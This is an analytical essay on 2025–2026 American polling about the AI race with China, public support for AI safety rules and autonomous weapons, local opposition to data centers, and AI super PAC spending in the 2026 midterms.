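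The strongest evidence that the public shares the race view comes from RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). In the spring of 2025, RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10. Seventy-two percent chose 6 or higher, and 37 percent chose 10. They were about equally concerned about China leading. But the same people cared even more about oversight. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 48 percent gave a 10 to having a responsible body monitor the most capable AI systems. People can rate everything as vital on a scale like this, so their answers don't show what they would give up.

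Race appeals often stress that America is behind or about to be. Many people already believe this. In Pew's survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI and 12 percent thought America was, though America leads on most measures. Yet this belief doesn't seem to make people more eager to race. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead (43 percent to 30), but less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important (34 percent to 54). Many people also doubt that they would suffer if America lost. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that 62 percent of Americans did not expect to be worse off themselves if China became the more powerful country.

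### Slower progress for the sake of safety

In 2025 Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 percent wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules. But 79 percent also said it was important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59 percent must have favored both the rules and an American lead.

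Gallup's question didn't mention China, so people could choose safety without thinking about a rival. Change Research did mention China when it surveyed 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority still preferred stricter rules when told that China might take the lead. More Republicans favored the rules than opposed them. Neither poll named a particular rule, and people may like "safety" more than they would like a specific law that delayed a product they use.

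An older poll by America's New Majority Project had a result more favorable to racing than Gallup's. A plurality agreed that the CCP becoming the world leader in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development at home. But that poll asked people to compare two dangers, whereas Gallup asked them to compare two policies, and someone can fear China more than American AI and still want rules for American AI.

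Mentioning a rival makes a large difference to how people answer questions about weapons. Vigers and Lall report the answers to two questions from the Gallup survey in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*.

| Should the United States develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons? | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Asked without a condition | 39 percent | 48 percent |
| If other countries develop them first | 53 percent | 32 percent |

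Respondents opposed the weapons by nine points on the first question but supported them by 21 points on the second. The wording may explain part of the shift, but the second question also describes a different situation, in which America would face weapons it didn't have. The result suggests that a race appeal could build support for military spending, but the speaker would have to convince people that the rival is already building the weapons.

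### China beside jobs and electricity bills

When people have to rank their concerns, they tend to put competition with China low. Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026), a polling memo that advises the industry on winning voters over, reports a survey of 1,010 registered voters conducted from May 15 to 18. Respondents ranked seven priorities for data center policy. Protecting local land and water came first for 22 percent, protecting Americans' personal data from foreign access for 21 percent, and keeping local electricity prices low for 20 percent. Beating China in the AI race came first for 10 percent and last for 36 percent. So voters do worry about foreign governments, but more about their access to Americans' data than about their competition in AI.

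The same poll tested eight arguments for building data centers, including the claim that without investment in them "China will beat America in the AI arms race." The pollsters asked voters whether each argument made them more or less likely to support construction. For the China argument, "more" beat "less" by 30 points, close to the average of about 31. All eight arguments came out ahead, by 24 to 37 points, so people may have been agreeing with whatever favorable statement they had just heard.

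The Rainey Center's *Jobs Wins the Argument* (2026) used a better method in July, having 1,017 registered voters choose between two arguments at a time. An argument of average appeal would win half its contests. Arguments about blue-collar jobs won 65 percent, and those about economic growth won 60 percent. The AI arms race argument won 40 percent, and the warning that China would store Americans' data won 39 percent.

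The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) combines two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, one in February and March and one in June and July, which together covered AI's expected effect on 13 areas of life. Pessimists outnumbered optimists by 46 points on jobs and by 38 on American competition with China. Few people seem to expect AI to help in that competition, though it is unclear whether the pessimists meant that America would fall behind or that the rivalry would get nastier.

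It is harder to tell how much loss of control matters to voters. In the Rainey Center's May poll, 30 percent said their main worry about AI was that it would destroy jobs, 28 percent chose deepfakes and 20 percent cybersecurity. Fewer chose the destruction of humanity, and China wasn't an option. The poll therefore doesn't show how voters would choose between a Chinese lead and a greater risk of uncontrollable AI, the choice Amodei and Bessent argued about in September.

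### Has anyone tested the message?

None of these polls can show whether hearing a race appeal changes anyone's mind. For that, researchers have to give the message to some people at random, withhold it from others and compare their answers. Such experiments are rare, and the most relevant one is old. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a January 2019 report, describes a survey of 2,000 American adults from the previous year. Everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race between America and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, while three other groups each read a short news article:

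- A senior National Security Council official said America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and called for using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said whether America should invest more in military AI, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. The official's appeal to stay ahead changed their answers little. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, but Hawking's had no clear effect.

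This is weak evidence that race appeals fail. The control group had also read about an arms race, so the experiment measured only the added effect of a call to stay ahead. With about 500 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about nine percentage points or more in a yes-or-no answer. It could have missed a smaller effect that was still large enough to decide an election. Musk's result is also uncertain, because it was the only clear effect among six comparisons and may have depended on who was speaking.

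More recent experiments have tested other questions. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Support was higher among people who thought AI was beneficial and, unexpectedly, among people who saw greater risks in it. This is consistent with the idea that fear can increase support for military AI, but the study varied the weapons, not what people heard about China. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* describes a randomized experiment with four conditions that measured opinions before and after to find out which local investments the public would prefer from data center developers.

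The same design could test appeals about the AI race with China. One group would read about China, another about jobs, a third about China followed by a rebuttal, and a fourth about something unrelated. Everyone would then give their views on a specific safety law, a weapons program and a nearby data center, and answer the same questions again a few weeks later. Detecting a five-point difference reliably would take about 1,600 people per group, or 6,400 in all.

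### A data center next door

Data centers became the practical test of the appeal, because people who dislike them are asked to accept them for the sake of national leadership. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71 percent of respondents in a Gallup poll from March 2 to 18 opposed an AI data center in their area. At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 49 percent opposed. Much of the difference is probably because Annenberg offered a neutral answer, which 30 percent chose, while Gallup's four choices did not include one. By the summer, opposition in Annenberg's survey had risen to 61 percent overall and stood at 54 percent among Republicans.

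Trump defended data centers by saying that communities that resisted them would end up "backwards and poor" and that China would gain most from an AI slowdown, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'* (2026). The Rainey Center's tests suggest that the first argument, about prosperity, is more likely to persuade voters.

The appeal to competition with China did poorly when pollsters set it against the local burdens of data centers. In June, 54 percent of voters said more data centers were not worth the strain on electricity, water and infrastructure, while 29 percent said they were important for national security and competing with China, The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reports. Even Trump's voters were slightly more likely to choose the first answer, by 44 percent to 41, according to Power 107's *Poll*. The pollster, Mike Noble, blamed supporters'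 poor messaging. He may be right, but mentioning AI can also reduce support. In an August survey reported in ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), adults supported building data centers for banking, video and photo storage by 42 percent to 24, but were split 31 to 33 on data centers for training AI.

ITIF, a technology think tank, argues that a country can't lead in AI while opposing the infrastructure AI needs. This is true of the country as a whole, but no single town decides the race. A voter can, without contradiction, want America to have more data centers than China and want the next one built in another county. ITIF worries that if voters in every county think this way, nobody will build any.

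Money may win support for local data centers better than appeals to patriotism. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, or $240 million for a county of median size, though 22 percent wanted more than $1 million. The project also asked 3,200 adults to explain their views in their own words. Opponents talked most about water, resources and the environment, while supporters talked about jobs, community and the future. "China" was not among the most common words on either side.

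### The money and the candidates

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which had promised to oppose policies that helped China, wanted light federal rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Public First, which is separate from the polling firm that worked with ITIF, wanted stronger safeguards and had significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

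The largest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

The networks then became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from election filings in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

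Barack Obama advised Democrats in September to campaign on AI. ChinaTechNews' *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) quotes him telling them to offer plans for safety and protecting children, and to explain "in very concrete ways" what they would do about lost jobs. The quoted advice doesn't mention China. It fits the polls well because it addresses the effects voters expect to feel themselves.

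### How to read the results

Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping them. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown unseated a senator he had called "the face of data centers." *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the Democrats who won the races for governor and senator in Texas had both promised to be tougher on data centers.

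These victories are little evidence of whether appeals about China persuade voters. Voters were also judging an unpopular war with Iran and a 44 percent rise in gas prices since the war began in February. Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those the pro-safeguards side supported, which suggests a bad year for Republicans more than a rejection of either side's AI policy. Spending totals also don't show how many of the networks' ads mentioned China.

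The local ballot measures are better evidence because they concerned only data centers. Voters in ten states decided 41 of them, and all but one went against data centers, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Places that held these votes probably had more opposition than most, so the results exaggerate opposition in the country as a whole. Still, the votes came less than two months after the president told communities that refusing data centers would make them poor and that slowing AI would help China. In Ohio, the towns of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, which would rule out the large ones that train frontier AI but allow smaller ones.
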